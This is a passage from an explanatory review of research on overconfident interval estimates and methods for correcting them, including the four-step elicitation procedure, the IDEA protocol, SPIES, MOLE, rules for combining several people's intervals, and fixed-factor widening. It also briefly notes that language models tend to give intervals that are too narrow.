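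Language models also give intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time, and the hit rate hardly changed as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model infers a full distribution of possible answers but, on each query, treats a random part of it as the whole. If that part holds 65% of the probability, asking for more confidence can't raise the hit rate much above 65%. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that newer models' 95% intervals contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, and that more reasoning effort did not reliably help. Models are not always too confident,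 though. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), they estimated an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years of the right answer, and were that close 92% of the time. Models' intervals are weak evidence for Moore's theory, because models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits.

Moore's theory has a gap, because neglecting some ways of being wrong leads to overprecision only if nothing corrects for it. A surveyor who has no idea what might go wrong can still look up how far past estimates were from the final cost and set the interval accordingly. Weather forecasters can't list everything that might affect tomorrow's temperature, but the best of them give intervals that contain it about as often as they should. They learn the outcome every day, so they know how large their errors tend to be without knowing the causes. The theory therefore applies best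 to people who have no record of past errors.

If neglect is the cause, people should also give wider intervals after thinking about how they might be wrong. But when Gomilsek and colleagues had people argue against their first estimates, hit rates barely changed. An experiment like this can hardly count against the theory, because the theory does not predict how many reasons would be enough or how overprecise someone should be on a given question. A defender could say that people had considered only a few of the many ways they could be wrong.

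## How does the four-step procedure work, and how well?

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step procedure in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. It asks experts for a range and a best guess without naming a confidence level, and then asks how sure they are of the range. The procedure does not depend on any one explanation of why intervals are too narrow, so people who need estimates can use it before psychologists agree on the cause.

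Suppose a park manager wants to know how many native plant species grow in a small reserve and asks a botanist. Hanea and Hemming, in *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, give this wording for the questions:

1. "Realistically, what do you think is the lowest plausible value?" The botanist says 20.
2. The manager asks the same about the highest plausible value. The botanist says 50.
3. "Realistically, what is your best estimate?" The botanist says 30.
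4. The manager asks how confident the botanist is that the interval from lowest to highest captures the true value. The botanist says 60%.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues compared the four-step procedure with the fixed-level one, in which the manager would ask the botanist for a best guess and for two bounds that form, say, an 80% interval.

### The reason for each step

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain the wording and order of the questions in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. "Realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving limits that are certain to be right but uninformative, such as 0 and 1 for a probability. The bounds come first so that experts think about the evidence for extreme values before a best guess can anchor them. Each bound also has its own question, a format that had raised hit rates in Soll and Klayman's experiments.

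The four-step procedure includes a confidence question because people are better at judging an interval than at producing one for a given confidence level. They first give the range that comes naturally, then estimate how likely it is to contain the true value.

This can reduce overconfidence even if the range stays the same, because the expert's own confidence figure is usually closer to the real hit rate than the 80% or 90% an asker would have demanded. The analyst can then widen the range to reach the level the asker needs. As with the normalised ratings of Sieck and colleagues, part of the correction comes from the analyst's calculation rather than the expert's judgement.

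The practical guide recommends accepting only confidence levels between 50% and 100%. An expert who is 40% sure of a range must think the truth is more likely to be outside it, and Hemming and colleagues say that experts rarely believe this. But some of Teigen and Jørgensen's participants put the chance at 50% or less, and even that was too high. A 50% minimum would make the estimates of those below it even more overconfident.

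### Putting intervals on one scale

If five botanists answer the manager's questions, they may state five different confidence levels. To compare their ranges or calculate a hit rate, the analyst first converts them all to one level, usually 80% or 90%. Let L be the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the stated confidence and S the target level. The usual rule stretches or shrinks each side of the interval in proportion to S/C:

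- new lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C
- new upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

The botanist gave bounds of 20 and 50, a best guess of 30 and a confidence of 60%. For a target of 80%, S/C is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound moves from 10 species below the best guess to 13.3 below, and the upper bound from 20 above to 26.7 above, so the 80% interval runs from 16.7 to 56.7.

If a new bound falls outside the possible values, the analyst replaces it with the nearest possible value. If the botanist's lowest value had been 5, the formula would have given −3.3 species, and the analyst would have used zero. This doesn't reduce the number of hits, because the true number of species can't be negative.

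The rule assumes that each extra species of width adds the same amount of confidence, as it would if the botanist's probability were spread evenly on each side of the best guess. Most people probably give less probability to values farther from their best guess, so the last few points of confidence need more width than the first few. On a normal curve, the central 60% extends 0.84 standard deviations either way and the central 80% extends 1.28, so the interval should grow by a factor of 1.52 rather than 1.33, to about 14.8 to 60.5 species.

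This choice of rule affects how overconfident people look. The last column of the table gives the hit rate of an expert whose beliefs follow a normal curve and whose stated confidence is exactly right, after an analyst has used the linear rule to convert the intervals to 80%:

| Stated confidence | Linear factor | Normal-curve factor | Hit rate after linear rescaling to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.60 | 1.90 | 72% |
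| 60% | 1.33 | 1.52 | 74% |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.24 | 76% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 86% |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 90% |

A perfectly calibrated expert who says 60% looks overconfident by 6 points, and one who says 90% looks underconfident by 6. If the target is 90%, the expert who says 60% would have a hit rate of 79%, which is 11 points too low.

The normal curve can't convert an interval that an expert is 100% sure of, because no finite range on the curve holds all of the probability. It also requires more information than the four questions provide. The botanist never says whether 30 is a mean, a median or the most likely value, or how much of the remaining 40% lies above 50 species and how much below 20.

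Hemming and colleagues defend the linear rule as easy to explain and free of assumptions about the shape of the distribution, though it behaves as if the distribution were flat. In their experience, fitting a curve makes little difference to the graphs that experts see or to the discussion that follows. This is a good defence for graphs but a weaker one for hit rates, where the choice between the rule and a curve can change the result by as much as the difference between two ways of asking for the estimates.

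There may be no correct 80% interval to recover. Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* that experts do not hold clear probability distributions before anyone asks for them, and that the procedure partly shapes their beliefs. The best check is to show the botanist the new range of 16.7 to 56.7 and ask whether they are 80% sure it contains the true value.

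Researchers have mostly used the linear rule. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, by Mandel and colleagues, and *A structured elicitation method to identify key direct risk factors*, a study of natural-resource management, both used it with a target of 80%. Hanea and Hemming describe it with a target of 90%. *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* appears to give the ratio upside down, dividing the expert's confidence by the target, which would narrow the botanist's range to between 22.5 and 45 species instead of widening it. The error may be in the write-up and not in the calculation, but it is easy to make, and the resulting interval still looks reasonable.

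### The three studies of 2010

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the procedure on experts making predictions in their own fields. In two studies, 21 and then 24 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious diseases. In a third, 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates.

The procedure reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Across the three studies, 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The experts' long-run hit rate could therefore plausibly be between about 60% and 76%, which is still below 80%.

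Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial decrease compared with previous studies. It is substantial compared with the 39% hit rate that Soll and Klayman found in the range format, but their three-fractile format reached 66% without any confidence question. Earlier studies also tested different people on different topics, and hit rates vary a great deal between topics. The gap between 68.1% and the older figures could come from the confidence question, the separate bounds, the choice of experts or the choice of quantities.

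Comparing the two procedures within the same studies is a fairer test. In the second and third studies, the four-step procedure appeared to do better, by an average of 0.61 standard deviations (Cohen's d; 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18). If experts' hit rates have a standard deviation of about 18 points, as in one of Block and Harper's experiments, the estimated advantage is about 11 points, with an interval from less than 1 point to 21.

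An advantage of 1 point would not justify an extra question, while one of 21 points would make the procedure one of the best remedies known. The two studies had only 58 experts between them, too few to distinguish these possibilities. With a separate group for each procedure, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.61 requires about 43 people per group, and an effect half as large requires about 170 per group. Small studies that reach statistical significance also tend to overstate the effect, because a small sample only produces a significant result when the observed difference is large.

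Rescaling adds more uncertainty to the comparison, because only the four-step intervals need it. If Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used the linear rule, as later researchers did, the direction of the error depends on how confident their experts were. If most of them said 60% or 70%, the rule widened their intervals too little, and the real advantage is larger than 0.61. If most said 90% or more, the rule left their intervals too wide for an 80% level, and the real advantage is smaller.

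### Does the order of the questions matter?

Mandel and colleagues ran three online experiments with a total of 550 people from Canada and the United States. Each person answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages. Some were general knowledge questions, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Others were about the survey's participants, such as how many had petted a cat in the last three days, so nobody could look up the answer.

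Half of the people gave their best guess first, followed by the lowest value, the highest value and their confidence. The others gave their best guess last, after the bounds and the confidence. Neither order is quite the original one, in which the best guess comes third and the confidence last. Mandel and colleagues rescaled the intervals to 80% and found these hit rates:

| Experiment | People | Best guess first | Best guess last |
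|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| 1b | 217 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges or on people's confidence in them. In their third experiment, Soll and Klayman had also found that it made no difference whether people gave the median before, between or after the bounds.

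This counts against one of the stated reasons for the procedure. If a best guess anchored people or strengthened a favourite answer, those who gave it first should have given narrower ranges. The results also did not reproduce the gain that Block and Harper found from writing down a guess first. Here, people who guessed first had a hit rate that was either lower or almost the same.

Asking for the best guess last made it slightly more accurate. These guesses were off by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 22 when people gave them first. Pooled across the three experiments, the effect size was 0.285, with a confidence interval from 0.117 to 0.453. Mandel and colleagues doubt that this justifies three extra questions if the asker only wants a better guess. But a planner who needs the bounds anyway loses nothing by asking for them first.

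The experiments do not test the main claim of Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. All participants answered separate questions about the two bounds and chose their own confidence level. No group gave intervals for a level set by the researchers, so the experiments can't show whether stating one's own confidence helps.

They do provide another estimate of people's calibration with a version of the procedure. The average hit rates in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%, slightly lower than the experts' 68.1% in 2010. The linear rule explains little of the shortfall, because people's stated confidence averaged between 73% and 76%, and a calibrated person who always said 74% would have a hit rate of about 78% after rescaling. The ranges covered about 42 points of a 100-point scale on average and still missed about a third of the time.

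When people used the procedure online, about a quarter of their sets of answers in the first two experiments were incomplete or impossible, for example with a best guess above the highest value. Reminders next to the questions raised the share of usable sets to 89% in the third experiment. Mandel and colleagues left out the unusable sets, and people who gave many of them scored lower on a reasoning test, so the hit rates describe the more careful participants.

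### The IDEA protocol and the Great Barrier Reef

Most people who meet the four questions today do so as part of the IDEA protocol, a procedure for collecting judgments from a group of experts. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert researches the questions and answers them privately, using the four steps.
2. **Discuss.** The organisers rescale the intervals to one confidence level and show everyone the group's answers under code names. A facilitator asks what might make the true value higher or lower. The aim is to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts do not have to agree.
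3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private. If the rescaled interval does not match what they believe, they should change it.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions. A research team then refined it in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. For the probability of a single event, IDEA omits the confidence question because people find it hard to say how sure they are of a probability. Its success at forecasting political events is therefore not evidence for the four-step procedure.

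The best data on quantities come from Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants, mostly marine researchers and managers, to predict 14 quantities on Australia's Great Barrier Reef over the following months, including the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef, the discharge of the Burdekin River and the number of stranded turtles. They assigned the participants at random to eight groups. After the first round, 18 people dropped out, which left 58. The researchers also excluded the turtle question, leaving 13, because the agency collecting the turtle data changed its method.

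Hemming and colleagues rescaled all intervals to 80% confidence with the linear rule. In the first round, the median participant's intervals contained the true value 69% of the time. The groups' averaged intervals also had a median hit rate of 69%, which rose to 77% after the discussion, close to the 80% target.

The typical group's improvement from 69% to 77% was only one more hit, from nine to ten of the 13 events. Four groups gained one hit, one group lost one, and the other three stayed the same. Averaging the intervals of all 58 people gave nine hits both before and after the discussion.

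Individuals improved unevenly as well. After the discussion, 45 of the 58 changed at least one interval. Of these, 25 had a better hit rate, 12 had the same one and 8 had a worse one. The researchers note that the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion or feedback, so a second look at the questions might have improved the hit rates as much.

Some of the benefit came from correcting simple mistakes. On the starfish question, one participant had written 60 per tow of a diver behind a boat and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. Catching such mistakes is valuable, but it does not make people better at judging how much they know.

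Hit rates differed more between men and women than between the two rounds. In the first round, the median hit rate was 61% for men and 81% for women, whose intervals were somewhat wider. Klayman and colleagues had found a similar difference with ordinary intervals. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants were not among those their colleagues had recommended.

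### How much can 13 questions show?

Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, used the reef data to illustrate how hard it is to judge one expert's calibration. They note that organisers usually ask fewer than 20 questions with known answers. An expert with a true hit rate of 80% would get nine or fewer of 13 questions right about a quarter of the time, so a score of 69% is weak evidence about that expert's calibration. Nobody could score exactly 80% on 13 questions, because that would take 10.4 hits.

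They also criticise the common practice of comparing an expert's hit rate directly with the stated level. If only an exact match counts as good calibration, a perfectly calibrated expert passes a test of 10 questions about 30% of the time and a test of 50 questions only 14% of the time, so adding questions makes the test worse. They propose instead assuming that an expert is poorly calibrated until the answers show a hit rate within, for example, 5 percentage points of the target. This test is sounder, but it needs more questions than most organisers can ask. They add that rescaling further separates what the analyst scores from what the expert said.

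All 58 participants faced the same 13 events, and an unusually warm season would have made many of them miss together, so pooling them does not solve the problem. The 69% is therefore only a rough guide to how other experts would do on other events.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, knew of no experiment large enough to compare IDEA properly with its two main alternatives. They also say the idea that asking for bounds improves a best estimate of an event's probability is sensible but not sufficiently tested. Two of the three helped develop IDEA, so they had no reason to understate the evidence for it.

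### Later uses

By 2015, conservation scientists had adopted the four questions for several problems, including koala population trends. In a study of rabies in northern Australia, researchers asked experts how many boats reach the Cape York Peninsula from Indonesia, how long they stay and how many dogs they carry. Researchers ask experts in such cases because nobody knows the true values, so the answers can't show whether the procedure worked.

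Researchers can get around this by adding questions whose answers they know. The natural-resource study did so and gave more weight to the experts who did better on those questions. The experts answered with ellipses rather than simple ranges. The researchers rescaled each ellipse to 80% around the best estimate and scored it by how much of it overlapped with the correct answer.

Some later users have dropped the confidence question. In *Assessment of the Current Surveillance System for Human Leptospirosis in Ecuador*, experts gave a lowest value, a highest value and a best estimate for each part of the system for detecting this bacterial disease. This follows IDEA's advice for probabilities. But without a stated confidence, there is no level to compare with the hit rate, so nobody can tell whether a range is too narrow. A modeller who treats the two bounds as a 90% or 95% interval brings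 back the overconfidence that the confidence question was meant to reduce.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA and the four questions to estimate the parameters of models of harm from AI. Experts estimate each parameter at several levels of AI capability, write down their reasons, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The template for the best-guess question asks about an event. If the answer is a probability, the expert has to say how sure they are of a range of probabilities, which is the kind of judgment that IDEA's own guide avoids. Checking such an answer would take a long record of similar events, which doesn't exist yet for new kinds of harm.

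## Which other methods make intervals better calibrated?

In the four-step procedure, an expert still has to name two bounds. In some other methods, the expert instead gives probabilities or makes simple comparisons, and a computer works out the range from these. Others correct people's intervals afterwards by combining or widening them.

### Giving a probability to every range

Haran and colleagues call their method Subjective Probability Interval Estimates, or SPIES. It has three steps:

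1. The asker divides all the possible values into ranges, or bins, with an open-ended bin at each end if the quantity has no natural limits.
2. The judge states the probability that the true value is in each bin. The probabilities must add up to 100%.
3. A computer builds an interval at whatever level the asker needs. It starts with the most likely bin and keeps adding the likelier of the two neighbouring bins. If a whole bin would go past the target, it takes only part of it.

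Suppose someone forecasts the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month from now:

| Temperature (°F) | 40–49 | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 45% | 25% | 10% |

For a 90% interval, the computer starts with the 60s, then adds the 70s and the 50s to reach 85%. It adds half of the 80s for the remaining 5 points, so the interval runs from 50°F to 85°F. The same answers give a 70% interval from 60°F to 80°F, without further questions.

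Haran and colleagues expected this to work because judges have to consider extreme values that they would otherwise overlook. They compared the method with 90% intervals in the range format in three experiments:

| Quantity | People | Hit rate, range format | Hit rate, SPIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington, DC | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

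In the Pittsburgh experiment, the SPIES intervals had a higher hit rate than the two-point intervals, though the two were about equally wide on average. The widths of the two-point intervals varied nearly twice as much from person to person, which may explain their lower hit rate.

The two temperature experiments favored SPIES. In Washington, the bins covered either −15°F to 84°F or −65°F to 134°F. Both scales are centred near 35°F, and the actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. People who knew nothing about the weather would have included the right answer if they put most of their probability in the middle of the scale. The experiment on presidents is a better test, because the true years were spread across the scale and everyone knew that it ran from 1900 to 1999. In that experiment, SPIES intervals still missed the true year 23% of the time instead of the intended 10%.

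The number of bins also affects how wide the intervals are. In the Washington experiment, people who saw ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average. Beliefs about the weather shouldn't depend on how finely the scale is divided, so people who saw the same scales cut into twenty bins should have used about 8.5. They used only 6.4, so their intervals were narrower.

### Does filling in a distribution make people less sure?

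Hu and Simmons (2023) argue in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that the comparison is confounded. People who see a row of bins may feel they should put something in most of them, even bins they think are impossible. This would widen their intervals without making them less sure of their answers.

They ran ten preregistered studies in which people first made a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score or what share of other participants preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some then filled in a distribution, others gave a 90% interval, and the rest did neither. Finally, everyone rated their confidence in their prediction from 1 to 9 and stated the probability that it was right or, in most studies, within 3 or 5 points of the truth. In one study they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on it.

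Hu and Simmons expected that filling in a distribution would lower people's confidence, but it usually raised it. In the nine studies with a control group that made only the prediction, people who filled in a distribution gave probabilities between 1 point lower and about 5 points higher than the control group did. The increase was statistically significant in five of these studies, and there was no significant decrease in any of them. People were already overconfident, so any increase in confidence made them more overconfident. In the second study, for example, they thought they had a 61% chance of being within 5 points of the truth, but they were that close only 38% of the time.

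The last two studies tested which part of the task was responsible. Some people only ticked the bins that might contain the answer, which had no clear effect on their confidence. Others ticked bins and then gave each bin a probability, and their stated chance of being right was about 5 points higher than the control group's. More than 60% of the people who did both tasks gave some probability to a bin they had not ticked. This is the strongest evidence that SPIES intervals are partly an artefact of the form.

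Hu and Simmons think people become more confident because they see that most of the probability they assign falls near their own prediction. This increase in confidence is hard to reconcile with option fixation, which implies that considering every alternative should make people less confident.

Hu and Simmons's results are compatible with SPIES producing better intervals. Confidence in being within 5 points of the truth depends on the middle of a person's distribution, while the width of a 90% interval depends on its tails. Suppose someone predicts that a team will score 24 points and at first gives a 60% chance to scores from 19 to 29. After filling in a distribution, they might give that range 65% and spread the rest thinly over everything from 0 to 45. They would be surer of their prediction, but their 90% interval would be wider. In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, Hu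 and Simmons found wider 90% intervals from distributions than from direct requests.

A planner who needs a range cares about how often it contains the true value, whatever the judge feels. People rule out too much, so the truth will sometimes fall in bins that they consider impossible, and putting a few per cent into those bins can raise the hit rate. But the amount of extra width depends on the layout of the form, and may be too much or too little.

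### Choosing the closer of two values

Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, describe a method in which people never have to think of a number. They designed it for industries such as oil exploration, where firms invest heavily before they know what is in the ground. It works like this:

1. Someone other than the judge sets a very wide starting range.
2. The computer picks two random values from the range, and the judge says which is closer to the truth and how sure they are, from 50% to 100%.
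3. If the judge is 100% sure, the computer removes all the values that are closer to the rejected number. Otherwise the range stays the same.
4. After ten rounds, the values that remain form the judge's interval.

Suppose the starting range for the length of the Nile is 0 to 15,000 kilometres. The computer offers 1,000 and 7,000, and the judge is certain that 7,000 is closer, so the computer removes everything below their midpoint, 4,000. It then offers 5,000 and 8,000, and the judge is 70% sure that 5,000 is closer. The computer removes nothing this time, but it records a best guess of 5,900, which is 70% of the way from 8,000 to 5,000. At the end it averages these guesses, leaving out any from pairs that lie outside the final range.

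The rule for the best guess is crude, because the guess always falls between the two values offered. A judge who thinks the river is 9,000 kilometres long would choose 7,000 over 1,000, and might be 95% sure of it, but the computer would record a best guess of 6,700. Averaging over several random pairs should remove some of this error.

The method preserves uncertainty because people start with a wide range and remove only the values they can rule out, instead of working outwards from a best guess and stopping at the first plausible bound. The final interval is therefore meant to be a 100% interval, and an analyst who needs an 80% interval has to fit a distribution to the range and the best guess.

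Welsh and Begg compared the MOLE method with direct requests for a minimum and a maximum in four experiments. In the first, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen, which varied from 100 to 300. Their direct ranges contained the true number between 22% and 27% of the time, and their MOLE ranges about 85% of the time. The MOLE ranges were more than three times as wide, at 264 circles against 72 to 84. A fixed range from 100 to 300 would have been narrower and would always have contained the true number. The best guesses from the MOLE method had a correlation of 0.64 with the true numbers, while the centres of the direct ranges had almost none. Welsh and Begg suspect that students found the direct tasks very hard or were not trying.

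The second experiment tested whether people simply benefit from answering several times. Each of the 36 participants whose answers counted judged one picture with MOLE. They also gave ten direct ranges for another picture in a row, and ten for a third picture that reappeared among 30 others. Welsh and Begg joined each set of ten ranges into one, from the lowest minimum to the highest maximum:

| Procedure | Hit rate | Average error of best guess | Time |
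|---|---|---|---|
| MOLE | 91% | 22% | 3 minutes |
| Ten ranges, mixed with other pictures | 89% | 24% | 17 minutes |
| Ten ranges in a row | 69% | 31% | 4 minutes |

MOLE was no more accurate than ten separated attempts at an ordinary range, so most of its advantage may come from repetition. But MOLE was much faster, and people can't forget a general-knowledge question between attempts as easily as they can forget a picture of dots.

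In the third experiment, 60 people answered 15 general-knowledge questions. MOLE ranges contained the answer 72% of the time, compared with 37% for direct ranges. A third group gave a range, imagined that it had missed, decided whether the answer was more likely to be above or below it, and then revised the range. Their hit rate was 39%, so the revision hardly helped. The median error of the best guesses was about 50% in all three groups.

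The starting ranges weaken this comparison. For ten of the questions, the researchers set the starting range from zero to two or five times the right answer, so the range contained the right answer unless people wrongly ruled it out. Nobody could set a range this way without knowing the answer. The other five questions asked for percentages, so their ranges started at 0 to 100%. On these, MOLE ranges contained the right answer 67% of the time, compared with around 50% for the other methods.

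In the fourth, more realistic experiment, 158 oil-industry employees forecast prices and weather 7 and 28 days ahead. Their MOLE ranges contained the outcome about 93% of the time and their direct ranges about 75%. Here the researchers had to guess the starting ranges, and for American participants the one they set for silver was so narrow that some people could not have captured the true price whatever they chose. Welsh and Begg dropped the question from the American results, which a company using the method could not have done.

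### Combining several people's intervals

Instead of changing the question, an analyst can ask several people and merge their answers. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler proposed four simple rules for this, which Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, tested on data from earlier experiments. Suppose three botanists give 90% intervals of 20 to 40, 30 to 50 and 45 to 75 for the number of plant species in a reserve:

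| Rule | What the analyst does | Combined interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Averages the lower bounds, then the upper bounds | 32 to 55 | 23 |
| Median | Takes the middle lower bound and the middle upper bound | 30 to 50 | 20 |
| Enveloping | Takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound | 20 to 75 | 55 |
| Probability averaging | Fits a normal curve to each interval, averages the probabilities and reads off the 5th and 95th fractiles | 24 to 69 | 46 |

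Averaging people's intervals always produces one as wide as the average individual's, so it can raise the hit rate only by moving the centre closer to the truth, as errors in different directions cancel. This explains why averaging the intervals of all 58 participants in the Great Barrier Reef study did not bring the hit rate up to 80%. Probability averaging gives a wide interval when people disagree, because their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

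Park and Budescu added a quartile rule for groups of at least four. It uses the lower quartile of the lower bounds and the upper quartile of the upper bounds, which ignores the most extreme answers. They drew many random groups of different sizes and counted how often the combined intervals contained the true value.

Individuals' 90% intervals for Glaser and colleagues' knowledge questions had hit rates of 33% on general topics and 22% on economics and finance. Averaging and taking the median raised these rates slowly, and the rates never came near 90%. Enveloping raised them to nearly 100% in large groups, so the intervals were too wide. Probability averaging worked well on one set of topics and overcorrected on the other. With Soll and Klayman's 80% intervals, averaging, taking the median and probability averaging never produced hit rates above 65%, but the quartile rule produced a hit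 rate of 82% with groups of eight.

The quartile rule did less well with Budescu and Du's stock forecasts, where individuals' 90% intervals already had a hit rate of 82%. In groups of four or more, the quartile rule produced hit rates above 90%, and enveloping reached 99% with eight people. The median did best on these forecasts. Park and Budescu therefore recommend the quartile rule for very overconfident groups, the median for slightly overconfident ones, and enveloping when only a few people are available.

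To follow this advice, an analyst has to know in advance how overconfident the group is, which requires test questions. In the simulations and professional forecasts in *Combining interval forecasts*, the best rule also depended on how closely related the forecasts were. If all three botanists rely on the same outdated survey, their intervals will be nearly identical, and none of the rules will correct the error they share.

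### Widening by a fixed factor

In 2025, Gelman proposed a method that one person can use with a calculator. The person makes a guess and puts reasonable bounds around it, without aiming for a particular probability. Gelman assumes that this range contains the truth 33% of the time, as the 50% intervals in Alpert and Raiffa's study did. Assuming a normal curve, the person multiplies the range's width by 0.67/0.43, or about 1.5, to get a 50% interval, then triples that interval's width to get a 95% interval. For quantities that can't be negative, the person widens the range on a logarithmic scale.

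Gelman tried this on the career passing yards of the American football player Tom Brady. The intuitive range was 20,000 to 100,000. Its centre on the logarithmic scale is about 45,000, and widening the range around that point gave a 50% interval of 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure was 89,214, which the original range already contained. Gelman acknowledged that one example can't test the method.

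A representative of a rating service for tournament players described a similar correction in a comment. Organisers imagined the best and worst levels at which a new player might perform, and the service divided that range by six to get a standard deviation. The results were poor until it divided by four instead, which makes the standard deviation 1.5 times as large, the same factor Gelman had calculated.

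The factor by which an intuitive range must be widened depends heavily on how often such ranges contain the true value. If they do so 33% of the time, producing a 90% interval requires a factor of 3.8. If they do so 45% of the time, the factor is 2.8. A person would need a record of past estimates to know which factor to use.

### Practice and feedback

Alpert and Raiffa gave students feedback and also urged them to widen their ranges, so we can't tell which of the two helped the students improve. Welsh and Begg cite earlier research in which urging people to give wider ranges, or telling them about the bias, did little. That suggests the feedback may have made the difference, though the questions the students answered afterwards were of the same general kind as before.

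Practice with one method may also improve the intervals people later give in the ordinary way. In the experiment on presidents, people who had already used SPIES gave 90% intervals that averaged 21 years wide, compared with 16 for people who had not. Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, reports three further experiments on this. Participants briefly saw 100 numbers on a screen, then gave a range that should contain exactly 90 of them. Haran could therefore score each interval individually by counting the numbers inside it.

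In the first of these experiments, with 155 people, intervals contained more of the numbers if people had done a SPIES task beforehand, even one with a completely different set of numbers. This suggests practice can carry over to new material. In the second, practice helped when the practice numbers were tightly clustered but had no effect when they were spread evenly across the scale. In the third, people saw the practice numbers for half a second, two seconds or eight seconds. Their later intervals were better only if they had seen the numbers for two seconds, and even then contained 78 of the 100 numbers on average instead of 90.

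Haran's explanation is that the task must create doubt. People who have barely seen the numbers have no belief for the bins to make them doubt, and people who have studied the numbers are too sure of their beliefs. An employer would struggle to ensure that a forecaster knows the right amount. Participants also gave their second estimate right after the first, so the experiments do not show whether any benefit lasts. Hu and Simmons tried to reproduce the carry-over effect and could not.

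Regular feedback on real forecasts has worked better, as the best weather forecasters show, but most experts do not get it. Welsh and Begg note that people in the oil industry make too few similar decisions, with too little feedback, to develop reliable intuitions.

### Hit rate, width and effort

The table compares each method with ordinary intervals from the same experiment or data:

| Method and task | Target | Ordinary hit rate | Hit rate with the method | Change in width | Effort |
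|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIES, Pittsburgh temperature | 90% | 74% | 88% | 1.3 times as wide | Nine probabilities |
| SPIES, election years | 90% | 54% | 77% | Twice as wide | Ten probabilities |
| MOLE, number of circles | 100% | 22–27% | 85% | 3.4 times as wide | Ten comparisons |
| Quartile rule, Soll and Klayman's questions | 80% | 39–57% | 82% | Wider | Eight people |

Widening alone would achieve much of the improvement from SPIES. SPIES made intervals with a 74% hit rate 1.35 times as wide. On a normal curve, that widening would raise the rate to 87%, and the observed rate was 88%. Doubling the width of an interval with a 54% hit rate would raise the rate to 86%, which is better than the 77% that SPIES achieved for election years. In all three SPIES experiments, the centres of the intervals were no closer to the truth than those of ordinary intervals. Widening by Gelman's fixed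 factor leaves the centre where it was, at least on the scale used for the widening, and takes far less effort than SPIES.

MOLE may also centre the ranges better. In the circles experiment, it reached a hit rate of 85%, whereas widening the direct ranges by the same factor would have given about 72%. But on typical general-knowledge questions, its best guesses were no better than direct ones, and it mainly prevented wild answers. It took about 90 seconds per question there, compared with 39 for a direct range and best guess.

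Averaging several people's intervals improves the centre without widening the interval. Enveloping, which takes the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, widens the interval but makes the centre less accurate. When Gaba and colleagues combined the forecasts of 59 brokerage analysts, the centres of the enveloped intervals moved further from the truth as the groups grew, while the centres produced by the other rules moved closer.

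Welsh and Begg suggest combining two methods, first running MOLE to rule out impossible values and then dividing the remaining range into bins for SPIES. The judge would then not have to rate bins they consider absurd. Hu and Simmons suspect that rating such bins causes much of the extra width in SPIES intervals, so the combined method might give narrower intervals than SPIES alone.
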